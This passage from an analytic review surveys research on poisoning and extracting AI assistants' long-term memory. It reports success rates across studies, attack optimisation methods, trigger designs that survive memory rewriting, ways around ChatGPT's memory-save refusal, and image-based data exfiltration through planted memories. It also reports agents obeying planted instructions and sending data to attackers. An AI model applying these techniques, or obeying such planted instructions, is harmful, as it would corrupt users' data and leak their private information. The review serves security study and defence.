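The rates for GPT-5.5 can be combined to estimate how often a whole attack on a behaviour goal would succeed. If the later conversation is related to the planted memory:

*0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50*

The three numbers are the injection, retrieval and usage rates. Their product implies that about half of all attempts would affect a later answer. Counting only strong influence lowers the usage rate from 0.54 to 0.37 and the product to 34%. For an unrelated conversation, the retrieval rate is 0.06 and the measured usage rate is zero, so the product is zero. But a true usage rate of up to about 3% could still produce no successes in 100 tests.

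Pulipaka and colleagues also ran the stages together on five of the six models, following each memory from the document to the later conversation. In related behaviour conversations with GPT-5.5, all 100 attempts planted the memory, the manager retrieved 95 of the memories, and 58 affected the answer. Chance could explain the difference between this 58% end-to-end success rate and the estimate of 50%. In the unrelated conversations, the manager retrieved five of 100 planted memories and none affected the answer.

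The next table makes the same comparison for all five models, using related conversations only.

| Model | Behaviour: product of separate rates | Behaviour: measured together | Action: product of separate rates | Action: measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 41% | 79% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 58% | 69% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 52% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 74% | 57% | 60% |
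| Kimi K2.6 | 67% | 69% | 63% | 66% |

For behaviour goals, multiplying the separate rates underestimates the combined run's success rate for every model, most of all for Claude. One possible reason is that Claude is more willing to use the memories it agrees to store. It used 82.5% of the planted memories that reached it in the combined run, compared with 69% in the separate test, which included memories it might have refused to store. Chance may also have contributed, since Claude stored a larger share of the memories in this sample than in the full set.

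The largest error in the other direction is for GPT-5.4 and agent actions, where the model stored about 80% of the memories in the combined run but 97% in the main injection test. The appendix describes the attack in the combined run only as one fixed attack, so a different template may explain the gap.

Claude's 3% end-to-end rate comes from three planted memories, all of which the manager retrieved and Claude then used. Three cases are too few to give its 100% usage rate much weight. If the attacker could try several templates and needed only one to work, Claude's end-to-end rate rose to 8%. GPT-5.5's rose only from 65% to 68%, because it had already stored most of the memories.

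These figures apply to one attempt and one later conversation of a known type. Suppose a user opens a hostile document in GPT-5.5, and one of her next 20 conversations concerns the subject of the planted memory. If the 58% rate applies to that conversation and the other 19 carry no risk, the average risk per conversation is 2.9%, but the chance that the memory affects her at least once is 58%. An attacker would get more chances to influence her by planting a preference on a topic people often ask assistants about.

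### The check on live products

Reconstructed settings might differ from the real ones, so the researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of four assistants' websites. The attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. It also worked in 16 of 25 attempts on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a result that appears only in the paper's appendix. In several Gemini runs, the assistant said it could not form memories, although the feature was on. In others, it said it had saved a memory, but none was visible.

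The researchers chose these attacks because each had already succeeded against the same model in the laboratory. They wanted to test their reconstruction of the products, and expected success rates close to 100% if it was accurate. Most of the attacks also worked on the products, except in Gemini. Because the attacks were selected this way, the results do not mean that 96% of all attacks on ChatGPT or Claude would succeed.

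The researchers tried only attacks that had succeeded in the laboratory on the real websites, so the website success rates shouldn't be read as rates for all attacks. All six agent-action attacks they tried on Claude's website succeeded, but only 13 of 200 had succeeded in the laboratory. If the other seven also worked on the website and the 187 failures still failed, the rate for the full set would be 6.5%. For Gemini, 67% of agent-action attacks succeeded in the laboratory, and half of the 12 successes tried on the website worked there. If half of all the laboratory successes worked on the website and the failures still failed, the rate would be about 34%. Both estimates might be too low, because some attacks that failed in the laboratory might succeed on the website.

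The check confirmed only the first stage, that real products would store the attacker's memories. It did not test whether they would retrieve those memories and act on them in later conversations. It also ran ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, so the 99.8% injection rate for GPT-5.5 was not checked in a real product.

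## Tests under conditions closer to real use

An assistant in daily use has a memory full of ordinary content. Its memory writer discards much of what it reads, and an attack may not take effect until many conversations later. In 2026, researchers began to include these conditions in their experiments. Planted memories still worked, but in some systems far less often than earlier results had suggested.

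### A memory that already holds ordinary content

A January 2026 study of health-record agents argued that the high success rates reported for MINJA, which plants false records through ordinary queries, came from idealised conditions. Later re-tests partly support this. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested MINJA against three agents, each with 2,000 harmless entries already in memory. When the system stored every interaction unchanged, MINJA succeeded on 45% of test queries for the personal agent, 6% for the medical agent and 29% for the financial agent, compared with the 76.8% average originally reported.

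Ordinary entries may therefore remove much of the effect even when the memory writer accepts everything. But these agents also differ from MINJA's original targets, and Wang and colleagues had little reason to tune MINJA because they were comparing it with their own attack.

*MemoryDojo*, a November 2026 benchmark, provides a cleaner comparison because it runs the same tasks with and without a harmless history. Each test is a sequence of sessions, each with one task, such as paying a bill or finding a file. Every session starts with an empty context window, but the memory carries over. After each session, the system updates the memory with a record of what the agent read and did. The attacker adds hostile text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and does not intervene again.

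The researchers tested five open-source memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of facts, and Mem0 extracts separate facts. Memora links its facts to records of the original sessions, and Letta has searchable archives and a small core memory that is always in the context. Using GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, they ran 31 sequences of 5 to 60 sessions for each of four attacker goals, or 124 runs per memory system. They then repeated the runs with about 48 harmless conversations already in memory.

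| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved hostile content (without / with history) | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded | Runs in which it succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% / 38.0% | 8.2% / 4.7% | 46.8% / 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% / 5.3% | 2.7% / 1.5% | 25.0% / 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% / 7.9% | 14.3% / 0% | 37.9% / 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% / 19.4% | 6.4% / 2.6% | 32.3% / 21.8% |
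| Memora | 74.4% / 44.2% | 8.4% / 5.3% | 60.5% / 45.2% |

The harmless history weakened the attack in every system. In A-MEM and Memora, it did so by competing for places in the search results. It did not make the agent less likely to act on what it retrieved, which happened in about 12% of retrievals with or without the history. The attack weakened most in Letta, probably because existing memories affected what entered its core memory.

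The paper also reports that A-MEM stored 97.58% of the injections, counting reworded and partial copies, but had an "attack success rate" of 8.06%. That rate is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal during the session in which it first read the hostile text, so it doesn't measure the later effect of the stored memories. The agent did this in 10 of 124 runs with the history and 9 of 124 without it, so ordinary content did not reduce the rate. The stored memories affected 4.66% of later tasks, spread over 39 of the 124 runs.

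The attack succeeded at least once in 31% of the runs. If it had had a 4.66% chance of success in each later task, independently of the others, that share would have been about 55%. The attack therefore succeeded repeatedly in some runs and never in most, so it can affect a few users repeatedly even when the average success rate per task is low.

### Memory writers that select and rewrite

Wang and colleagues found that a selective memory writer can stop an attack by dropping its trigger phrase as noise, storing the phrase separately from the false claim, or rewording it so that it no longer matches the later request. With Mem0, MINJA's success rate fell to 3% for the personal and medical agents and 14% for the financial one. AgentPoison, which relies on an exact trigger, succeeded in at most 2% of tests.

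Wang and colleagues then designed an attack around these obstacles. A linking sentence makes the trigger and the false claim depend on each other, so that the writer keeps them as one fact. The trigger resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite text. An optimisation procedure also chooses its wording to minimise two quantities:

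*Concentration = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − μ‖²*

*Isolation = (1/BN) Σᵢ Σₙ max(0, δ − ‖eᵢ − cₙ‖)*

Here *eᵢ* is the position in vector space of the *i*-th of *B* sample texts that contain the trigger, and *μ* is their average position. The first quantity is small when these texts lie close together, so a later query with the trigger lands near the planted memory. The points *cₙ* are the centres of *N* clusters of ordinary text. The second quantity penalises any text with the trigger that lies within a distance *δ* of one of these centres, which keeps the planted memory out of ordinary searches.

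On Mem0, the attack succeeded in 91% to 95% of test queries, all of which contained the trigger. Without the linking sentence, the memory writer still stored about half of the attempts, but the later search never found the complete hostile memory. Few users would type the trigger by chance, so an outsider would have to hide it in something the user later opens with the assistant. In a workplace assistant with shared memory, a hostile colleague could type it.

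The attack succeeded much less often when Claude Opus 4.6 also decided what to store. In Hermes, Wang and colleagues presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. Claude stored it in 20% of attempts and later followed it in 12%. GPT-5.4 stored it in 83% and followed it in 71%, and three other models did both in every attempt. When a separate memory system decided what to store and Claude only produced the answers, the attack succeeded in 88% of tests.

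Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may do more to keep a model from storing hostile memories than from acting on those already stored. This fits the sleeper-memory study, in which Claude often refused to save hostile memories but usually followed those it had saved. But the two settings differed in their software and test content, so Claude's role may not explain the whole gap.

MPBench, the benchmark in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, holds the model constant and compares two agents. Its researchers distinguish four ways in which text enters memory:

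- the agent obeys an explicit instruction to save something;
- it follows a standing policy, such as saving anything useful;
- it writes a summary during compaction;
- it turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

The researchers also list nine weaknesses that expose these channels. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or track where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which are vague about what to save and don't tell the summariser to filter by source. The other five are in the surrounding system. For example, nothing checks an entry before it is written, and saved procedures are refined automatically, which can build further steps around a hostile one.

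Researchers tested six kinds of attack with GPT-OSS-120B in OpenClaw and Hermes. In the table, "used" is the share of stored entries that influenced the answer to one related question in a later session.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect after a likely user reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
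| Repetition, so that compaction keeps the claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a successful task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Hostile step in a saved procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves entries more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw finds an entry only if it searches for it. In Microsoft's email experiment, success also depended on whether the agent checked its memory.

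The sleeper-memory study's main attack relied on a fake request from the user, so it left open whether agents would store a false fact that nobody had asked them to remember. The row for plausible false facts shows that OpenClaw rarely did, while Hermes stored nearly two thirds of them. The threat models' scenarios about false travel providers or network policies are therefore realistic for some agents but unlikely to succeed against others that use the same model.

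*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested email and calendar assistants with an attack called GhostWriter. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later sends the attacker messages meant for her. The researchers ran 16 scenarios five times each on five memory agents and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent's memory already held a simulated working week.

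The agents stored about 98% of the hostile content. Most of them saved every email in some form, so this figure is weak evidence about agents that choose what to save. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the text before saving it, stored less than 100%. On average, about 60% of the planted memories took effect. Torres and colleagues count only retrieved memories in this rate, so the share of all attempts should be somewhat lower. When they used a standard prompt-injection text instead, the agents stored it almost as often, but it took effect later in at most 16.7% of tests. In systems that save nearly everything, the attacker's main problem is getting the memory retrieved and used.

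### One text that must pass every stage

Changes that help hostile text get through one stage can make it fail at another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this with four existing attacks on four memory systems, using 100 cases. Rewording the attack text to improve retrieval lowered the average injection rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The retrieval rate fell from 93.1% for the original text to 77.9% for the version the memory writer stored.

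Their own attack, published in September 2026, therefore improves whichever stage is the current bottleneck. The attacker runs local copies of likely agents and scores the text from 0 to 1 for writing (*w*), retrieval (*r*) and use (*u*). Three losses then determine what to change:

*Writing loss = 1 − w*

*Retrieval loss = w(1 − r)*

*Use loss = wr(1 − u)*

Suppose *w* is 0.9, *r* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.2. The losses are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.36, so the program works on retrieval first because it has the largest loss, although use has the lowest score. Better instructions for the model would achieve little if the search usually missed the memory.

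Zang and colleagues tested 300 tasks in 12 combinations of memory system and agent framework, mainly with GPT-5.4. The memory store held 1,000 harmless memories, including the correct answers to the test questions. On average, 76.1% of attempts planted the intended content and 73.4% succeeded end to end. Without the attack, the agents met the attacker's goal in 0.35% of cases, so ordinary errors explain almost none of the attack's successes.

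These rates assume that the attacker has prepared the text on a copy of the right system. In a separate test, Zang and colleagues prepared one text on three combinations. Its success rate was 71% to 72% on those three and 66% to 69% on others that shared only some of their parts. An attacker may therefore not need to know exactly which agent will read a web page. The later questions still came from a subject the attacker had chosen in advance.

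### What happens over many sessions

In the *MemoryDojo* runs without the harmless history, success rates in four of the five memory systems were lower more than 30 sessions after the attack than in the first ten. In Letta, the rate stayed at about 15%, which fits the design of its core memory, where a stored entry is present in every session.

The timing of the attack also mattered in shorter sequences about one kind of work. When the researchers moved it from the first session to the middle, the share of later tasks in which it succeeded fell from 46% to 7% in Letta but rose slightly in Mem0, from 21% to 25%. A test that attacks only in the first session, when memory is empty, can therefore greatly overstate the risk for some systems. The order in which memories form also mattered in the MemForm study, which involved no attacker.

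Hostile content also multiplied, because an agent that obeys a planted memory may save a record of what it did, and that record can repeat the instruction. When the attack text was optimised for each memory system, between 37% and 63% of the sessions that retrieved hostile content got at least some of it from entries the system had created or altered after the original attack. Some sessions retrieved only these later entries, so deleting the original entry would not have protected them.

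Wang and colleagues tested whether maintenance would remove a planted memory. After the attack, they ran up to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue while the system merged, updated or forgot entries. The attack still succeeded on at least 90% of queries with the trigger after 40 rounds. Merging damaged ordinary memories more than the planted one. Accuracy on harmless questions fell from 93% after ten rounds to 81% after 40, while the attack's success fell from 96% to 92%. This is direct evidence for the threat models' assumption that hostile text can survive rewriting, but only for text optimised to do so.

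### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each headline rate counts.

| Study | Headline result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| *MemoryDojo* | 4.7% (A-MEM, with history) | All later tasks, on any subject |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 95% | Later queries that contain the trigger |
| *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* | 17.4% (OpenClaw), 64.7% (Hermes) | Stored entries, tested with a related question |
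| Torres and colleagues | About 60% | Retrieved entries, tested with a request the attack was designed for |
| Zang and colleagues | 73.4% | All attempts, tested with a question on the chosen subject |

One set of runs can give very different success rates, depending on what is counted. In *MemoryDojo* without the history, the attack on A-MEM succeeded in 8.2% of all later tasks, 22.3% of those within its target domain and 3.5% of those outside it. It succeeded at least once in 46.8% of runs. The 46.8% figure is most relevant to a user who wants to know whether an attack will ever affect her, and the 8.2% figure to a company that wants to know how many tasks will go wrong.

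The attacks also differ in strength and aim. In *MemoryDojo*, optimising the attack text for Letta raised success in single-domain sequences from 15% to 46% of later tasks. Retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%, so most of the gain came from the model following the retrieved text more often. In three of the benchmark's four domains, an attack succeeded only if the agent sent an email, a payment or a message that the user had not requested. That is probably harder to achieve than a changed recommendation, which counts as success for some of the attacks by Zang and colleagues.

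The studies also define "stored" differently. *MemoryDojo* counts text as stored if even a fragment of the hostile text is saved, while Wang and colleagues require both the trigger and the claim. Several of the studies use a language model to make such decisions, and a stricter judge would lower the reported rates even if the agents behaved the same way.

Results for the same attack can vary widely with the test conditions. Zang and colleagues tested GhostWriter on three memory systems (LangMem, LlamaIndex Memory and Mem0), each in three agent frameworks. Injection rates were 34% to 54% and end-to-end rates were 27% to 39%, well below those Torres and colleagues found. MINJA, however, succeeded more often on Mem0 in the tests by Zang and colleagues (40% to 53%) than in those by Wang and colleagues (3% to 14%). Zang and colleagues put MINJA's text into a tool result instead of a conversation,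 and their memory store held half as many harmless entries as the one Wang and colleagues used. Neither result establishes how well Mem0 resists MINJA, because both teams adapted the attack to their own set-up.

### What the researchers simulated

All of these experiments used invented or recorded material instead of a person's actual use of an assistant. The bank accounts, inboxes and calendars were simulated, and the harmless memories came from datasets or from scenarios the researchers wrote. For email, Slack and web content, MPBench gave the agent a block of text marked as untrusted, whereas a real agent would fetch the content itself and might see no such label. Wang and colleagues used Hermes as released, but they supplied both the attack and the later questions.

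Most of the tests also plant one specific claim or instruction. Testing for slow drift requires a different design, and a University of Calgary study includes such drift among its 2,614 simulated trajectories. Simulated sessions can follow one another within minutes, so a sequence of 60 tasks may not resemble months of use, in which the user's interests change and the developer updates the product. Because the requests were scripted, no user could question a strange answer, open the memory settings or delete an entry.

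## Experiments that read private data out of memory

Planted memories are false or hostile, but some attackers want the true ones. Researchers have studied three kinds of leak:

- *Extraction*: the attacker doesn't know what the store contains and tries to recover as many records as possible.
- *Membership inference*: the attacker already has a statement about someone and wants to know whether the store contains it.
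- *Cross-user leakage*: several people share a store, and the system gives one of them another's data, with or without an attacker.

The earliest extraction attacks suit business agents that use one shared memory store for many people, rather than consumer assistants, which normally keep each user's memories separate.

### Extraction from a shared agent

MEXTRA, an attack from 2025, targets the same kind of agent as MINJA, one that reuses other users' past queries as examples. The attacker asks the agent to output the examples it has retrieved. The request also has to fit how the agent works, because an agent that normally answers by running code may not print what it has read. The attacker needs no more access than any other user, but each query can reveal only the few examples the agent retrieved for it.

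An attacker who repeats similar queries will keep getting the same records. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ADAM*, addressed this by adapting each query to what the earlier ones revealed. Their attack estimates how the contents of the memory store are distributed, then uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to choose the next query, because queries with less predictable answers are more likely to return something new. They tested the attack on three agents, including EHRAgent, which answers questions about medical records.

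The researchers report success rates of up to 100%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker recovered every record. Suppose a query counts as successful if it recovers at least one new record. An attacker who sends 30 queries and recovers one new record with each has a success rate of 100%, but has taken only 3% of the records in a store of 1,000, or 60% in a store of 50.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores for both attacks against two agents: EHRAgent and ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting. The scores appear to be counts of recovered records. Each value in a second column is within a percentage point of the score divided by 90, which would fit a maximum of 90 recovered records (for example, from 30 queries that each return three).

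| Model | EHRAgent: ADAM | EHRAgent: MEXTRA | ReAct: ADAM | ReAct: MEXTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80 | 55 | 81 | 39 |
| Qwen2-72B | 82 | 54 | 75 | 40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 76 | 46 | 73 | 38 |
| Mistral-7B | 79 | 45 | 70 | 36 |

On this reading, ADAM recovered roughly one and a half to two times as many records as MEXTRA. The scores for both attacks date from April 2026, so the MEXTRA figures probably come from the comparison in *ADAM* rather than from MEXTRA's original tests. All four models are from 2023 or 2024. Wizwand doesn't list the size of the stores, so the share of records recovered is unknown.

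Either attack can expose other people's data only if the attacker is a legitimate user of a shared system, such as an employee who queries a hospital's records agent. Someone who tried the same queries on a personal assistant would get back their own memories.

### Another user's records in the search results

A shared store can expose data even when nobody tries to extract it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) explains that a simple memory search returns entries mainly by similarity to the query, without checking who may read them. A customer-support agent might retrieve billing notes meant only for the finance department.

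*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested an agent with memory in a simulated shop with 53 customers and notes from 910 earlier sessions. DeepSeek played both the agent and the customers. In 86 of 115 tasks, the five notes that best matched the request included another customer's record. Yet the agent accessed another customer's account in only one task, the same number as without memory.

According to the paper, this result doesn't show that memory is safe in such a shop. The experiment counted what the agent did with other customers' accounts, but in three quarters of the tasks those customers' records had already entered the context window. A customer who sent an extraction query at that point might have read them.

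*PiSAs* (2026) compared memory designs in a benchmark for agents that work for several users. The overall rate of visibility violations, in which information becomes visible where it shouldn't be, was 10.1% when each agent had only private memory and 36.5% in a hybrid design that included a shared store. Instructions to protect privacy did not eliminate the leaks from the shared store. But compared with the baseline, the hybrid design raised the completeness of the agents' work from 58.9% to 65.5% and halved the number of messages they exchanged, so a company has a reason to choose it despite the leaks.

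The obvious remedy is to label every memory with its owner and check the label before returning it. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug that defeated such a check in a real memory system. In its example, Alice wrote that she was meeting Mallory at 3pm. The system labelled her message correctly, but when it extracted a fact from it, it left the new entry's owner blank. The access rules treated blank entries as shared, so every other user could read about Alice's meeting.

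The developers fixed the bug with one line of code that copies the owner's label to the extracted fact. They also specified checks for the fix, including one that processes Alice's and Bob's messages together. They found the bug before it exposed any outside user's data. But any step that creates a new memory from an old one, such as merging or summarising, could lose the label in the same way.

Correct labels also don't help if an agent puts private information into a shared store. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) proposes a test for this. The researchers give each invented user private facts and leave them in ordinary-looking files in the agent's workspace, such as a half-completed loan application named "form.txt". They record whether the agent opens the file, and whether the fact reaches the memory writer, the user's own store or another user's store. They take the privacy labels from real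 people's survey answers, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another.

### A hostile tool connected to a personal assistant

Keeping each user's memory in a separate store blocks a stranger who has only their own account, but not necessarily someone who controls a tool the user has connected. An agent sends text to its tools and reads what they return, so a hostile tool could both influence the agent's memory searches and receive the results. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) tested such an attack, called SPORE, on agents with a separate store for each user.

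Text returned by the tool has to give the agent a command and steer the memory search towards a subject. Including the command in the same passage makes the search less precise, so SPORE first saves it in the agent's short-term memory and then returns only short phrases about possible subjects. It chooses phrases that reach parts of the vector space it hasn't yet searched. It also saves text that restarts the attack later, including in new sessions, so the attack can continue after reaching a platform's limit on tool calls.

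SPORE recovered 80.0% of the stored records with no limit on how often the attack could be triggered, and 47.0% with 20 triggers. These figures measure how much of the store the victim would lose, which a success rate per query does not. SPORE's setup is the closest of the extraction experiments to a single-user consumer assistant, though the user must first connect the hostile tool. The attack writes to memory in order to read from it, as Rehberger's did when he stole data from ChatGPT.

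Users may not be able to tell from their memory settings what such an attacker would obtain. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, found that they stored a wide range of personal and sensitive attributes, only some of which were revealed by visible memory and general questions. Some information could still be recovered after deletion. It also found that connecting memory to tools could let stored information leave the agent.

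### Confirming a suspicion

Membership inference can harm someone even if it reveals no new text. An employer who suspects a worker has an illness, for example, might only want confirmation. In *MRMMIA*, Chen, Pang and Wang (2026) tested an attack that asks an assistant several questions about one suspected memory. For a memory about a purchase, the questions might ask what the user bought, when and where, and how the assistant knows. An assistant might guess one detail from related memories, but it is less likely to guess every detail.

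A second model compares each reply with the suspected statement. In the basic version of the attack, the score is an average:

*s = (1/K) Σᵢ M(x, qᵢ, rᵢ)*

Here *x* is the statement, *qᵢ* is one of *K* questions, *rᵢ* is the assistant's reply to that question, and *M* measures how well the reply matches the statement. The paper also includes a constant weight. If *s* reaches a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the statement is in memory.

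Chen and colleagues defined three levels of access. A black-box attacker sees only the replies. A grey-box attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its reply, as the developer of an app built on the model might. A white-box attacker can also see which memories the system retrieved, as an employee with debugging logs might. The white-box attacker has little need to infer what a memory contains, since the logs may already show it.

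The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B with two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, using memories from three collections of conversations and personal facts. The next table shows how many stored statements the black-box attack identified at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of statements not in memory.

| Collection | Mem0 | MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| PerLTQA | 72.1% | 77.0% |
| LoCoMo | 45.2% | 56.7% |
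| MSC | 83.8% | 91.4% |

An older attack that asks for direct judgements about the statement identified none of the stored statements in the first two collections at this threshold. It did much better on AUC, a common measure of the chance that a random stored statement scores higher than a random unstored one. Its AUC on PerLTQA with Mem0 was 0.97, against 0.99 for the new attack. An attack with a high AUC can therefore still be useless to someone who must avoid false accusations.

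Even with few false alarms, the attack is much better at confirming a strong suspicion than at testing a long list of guesses. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 statements, of which ten are in memory. At the LoCoMo rate for Mem0, the attack would identify about five of the ten and wrongly flag about ten of the others, so two thirds of its positive results would be wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 were in memory, it would identify 226 and wrongly flag five.

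The main test also assumes that the attacker knows the exact wording of the stored memory, which the memory writer chose. Chen and colleagues give a regular user as their example of a black-box attacker, but the store they study belongs to one user, and they assume the attacker can't read other users' memories. On a consumer assistant, the attacker would need access to the victim's account, as a partner with an unlocked phone might have. That person could often open the memory settings instead, though the attack might still confirm something the settings don't show.

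### How using memory adds to it

All of these attacks start with private data already in memory. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, asked whether an assistant that uses its memory leads people to reveal more. In their experiment, the attacker later obtains the accumulated record without attacking the assistant, for example by breaking into an account, and uses a language model to infer facts about the user.

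The researchers created 300 simulated users from US census survey records, each with 24 attributes such as age, income and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and each user had 80 conversations with each of four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash). After each conversation, the model added a summary to the user's record. The model could read this record in later conversations in one condition but not in the other. The model then tried to infer all 24 attributes from the full record.

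On average, the models inferred 59.3% of the attributes correctly when they had used memory in the conversations and 53.3% when they had not. These averages give less weight to attributes closely related to others. The gap is about one and a half extra attributes per user, and it grew with the number of conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred more from the same records, 66.3% with memory and 58.5% without. The gap is more informative than either percentage alone, because a model can often guess attributes with few possible values.

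In one simulated case, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later conversation, the assistant assumes that the user works shifts, and the user confirms this and adds a new detail, which is also recorded. The counts are consistent with this pattern. Users stated an attribute in about 21% of their opening messages, with or without memory. After the assistant had replied, the rate was 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without.

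To test whether the process reinforces itself, the researchers continued the conversations for ten more sessions and removed every mention of some attributes from the assistant's replies. The number of attributes that users stated for the first time fell by 21, from 58 to 37 per 1,000. If each mention had affected only the user's next message, the drop would have been about nine. Each mention therefore also made later mentions and disclosures more likely.

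Simulated users could not easily avoid the model's guesses by refusing to answer. When they declined to discuss health insurance, the model then tended to guess that they were uninsured, whether or not that was true.

In a pilot with similar results, eight people each had 30 conversations about matters in their own lives, with the assistant's access to memory switched on or off every five sessions. The researchers told them not to state any of eight attributes directly. For all eight people, the assistant made more of its first correct inferences about these attributes with memory on than with it off, which would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time if memory made no difference. For seven, it correctly inferred at least one attribute they didn't remember stating. In the much larger trial by Akbulut and colleagues, disclosures also rose faster with memory, but the researchers counted them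 without analysing how sensitive they were.

This can happen in a single-user consumer assistant without a hostile tool or a shared store. In tests on the two open models, Kaneko and colleagues told the assistant not to state, assume or ask to confirm a user's attributes unless the user raised them. Average helpfulness across the two models did not change. With Qwen3.8-27B, the share of attributes that were inferred fell from 56% to 51%, almost the 50% found without memory. But when the stronger Kimi K3 read Qwen's records, the share fell only from 62% to 58%, compared with 53% without memory.

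## Demonstrations on products in public use

Security researchers also attack the products people use. They usually work by hand and publish a video or screenshots of an attack that succeeded. Such a report proves that the attack was possible on one product on one date, with whatever protections it had then. It can also reveal weaknesses that a laboratory copy would lack, such as a missing check in one app. But it doesn't give a success rate, the number of people attackers have targeted, or the harm they did.

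A demonstration without a success rate doesn't show how reliable the attack is, because researchers rarely count their failed attempts. If an attack works 5% of the time, a researcher who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). A video of that success would look the same as a video of an attack that works every time.

### False memories in ChatGPT

Johann Rehberger tested ChatGPT's memory in spring 2024, soon after he gained access to it. He tried to plant false memories through connected apps, images and web pages, and described the tests in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

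The attack worked well through connected apps, which had just given ChatGPT the ability to read Google Drive and OneDrive files during a chat. When Rehberger referred to a Google Doc in which he had written instructions, ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory and recalled them in a new conversation. Instructions in an uploaded image also worked. In both cases, the user only had to ask about a file that someone else had prepared.

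Planting memories through web pages was harder. ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's page but at first refused to save anything from it. He suspected that OpenAI had programmed the memory tool to switch off once the model had read a web page, but he then found two ways around the refusal. The first was to ask for an image and a memory together, since ChatGPT often obeyed requests for images. This worked two or three times. The second was to make ChatGPT wait for a later message from the user before saving the memory, which worked a few times but unreliably. He concluded that the protection probably relied on a model's judgement rather than a fixed rule.

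Hidden instructions could also delete all of a user's memories, and a single attack could add dozens of false ones. ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice when it changed its memory, which users could click to see the change. The notice was useful but easy to ignore, because it also appeared when ChatGPT saved something from an ordinary chat.

In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, Rehberger planted a memory that the user liked every question to be answered with a maintenance message. ChatGPT then gave that answer to everything, even in new chats, because each one loaded the same memory. A single stored sentence, worded as a preference, could therefore make ChatGPT useless until the user found and deleted it or turned memory off. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would not choose this goal, because the user would notice it immediately.

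Rehberger told OpenAI in May 2024 that text from outside could write to memory. OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that the attack damaged the integrity of stored data and affected every later conversation. Each description fits part of the problem. The model had treated a stranger's instruction as the user's, an error developers usually try to reduce through training. But the memory tool had also saved the change without the user's confirmation, and OpenAI could have added a confirmation step without retraining anything.

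PromptRiskDB's *Hacking ChatGPT’s Memories with Prompt Injection*, a third-party record of the Google Doc case, labels the case an "Exercise" and links to no entries for it in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An administrator who relied on CVE to decide what to fix could easily miss this kind of weakness.

### From false memories to stolen conversations

OpenAI fixed a related weakness after Rehberger used it to steal data. When a chatbot's answer includes an image, the app fetches the image from the web address given in the answer. An attacker who controls the answer can put the user's messages in that address, and the app then sends them to the attacker's server when it fetches the image.

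Rehberger had reported this route in April 2023. That December, OpenAI introduced url_safe, a check for whether an address is safe for the app to display. But each app had to run the check itself, and only the web version did. The iOS app remained vulnerable, and the Android and macOS apps came out in 2024 with the same weakness.

Without memory, the theft stopped when the conversation ended. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how Rehberger used memory to continue it in later conversations. When a user of the macOS app asked ChatGPT about a hostile web page or document, that content made ChatGPT store an instruction to include an image in its answers. The image, which could be invisible, sent the conversation to the attacker. Every new conversation loaded the instruction, so the attacker continued to receive both the user's messages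 and ChatGPT's replies.

Rehberger later extended the attack so that the attacker could change its goal after planting the memory. In *Trust No AI* (2024), he describes a demonstration at the Black Hat Europe conference in which a compromised memory made ChatGPT repeatedly contact a central server for new instructions, similar to the way criminals control networks of infected computers. In most experiments on planted memories, by contrast, the attacker has to choose the goal before planting the memory.

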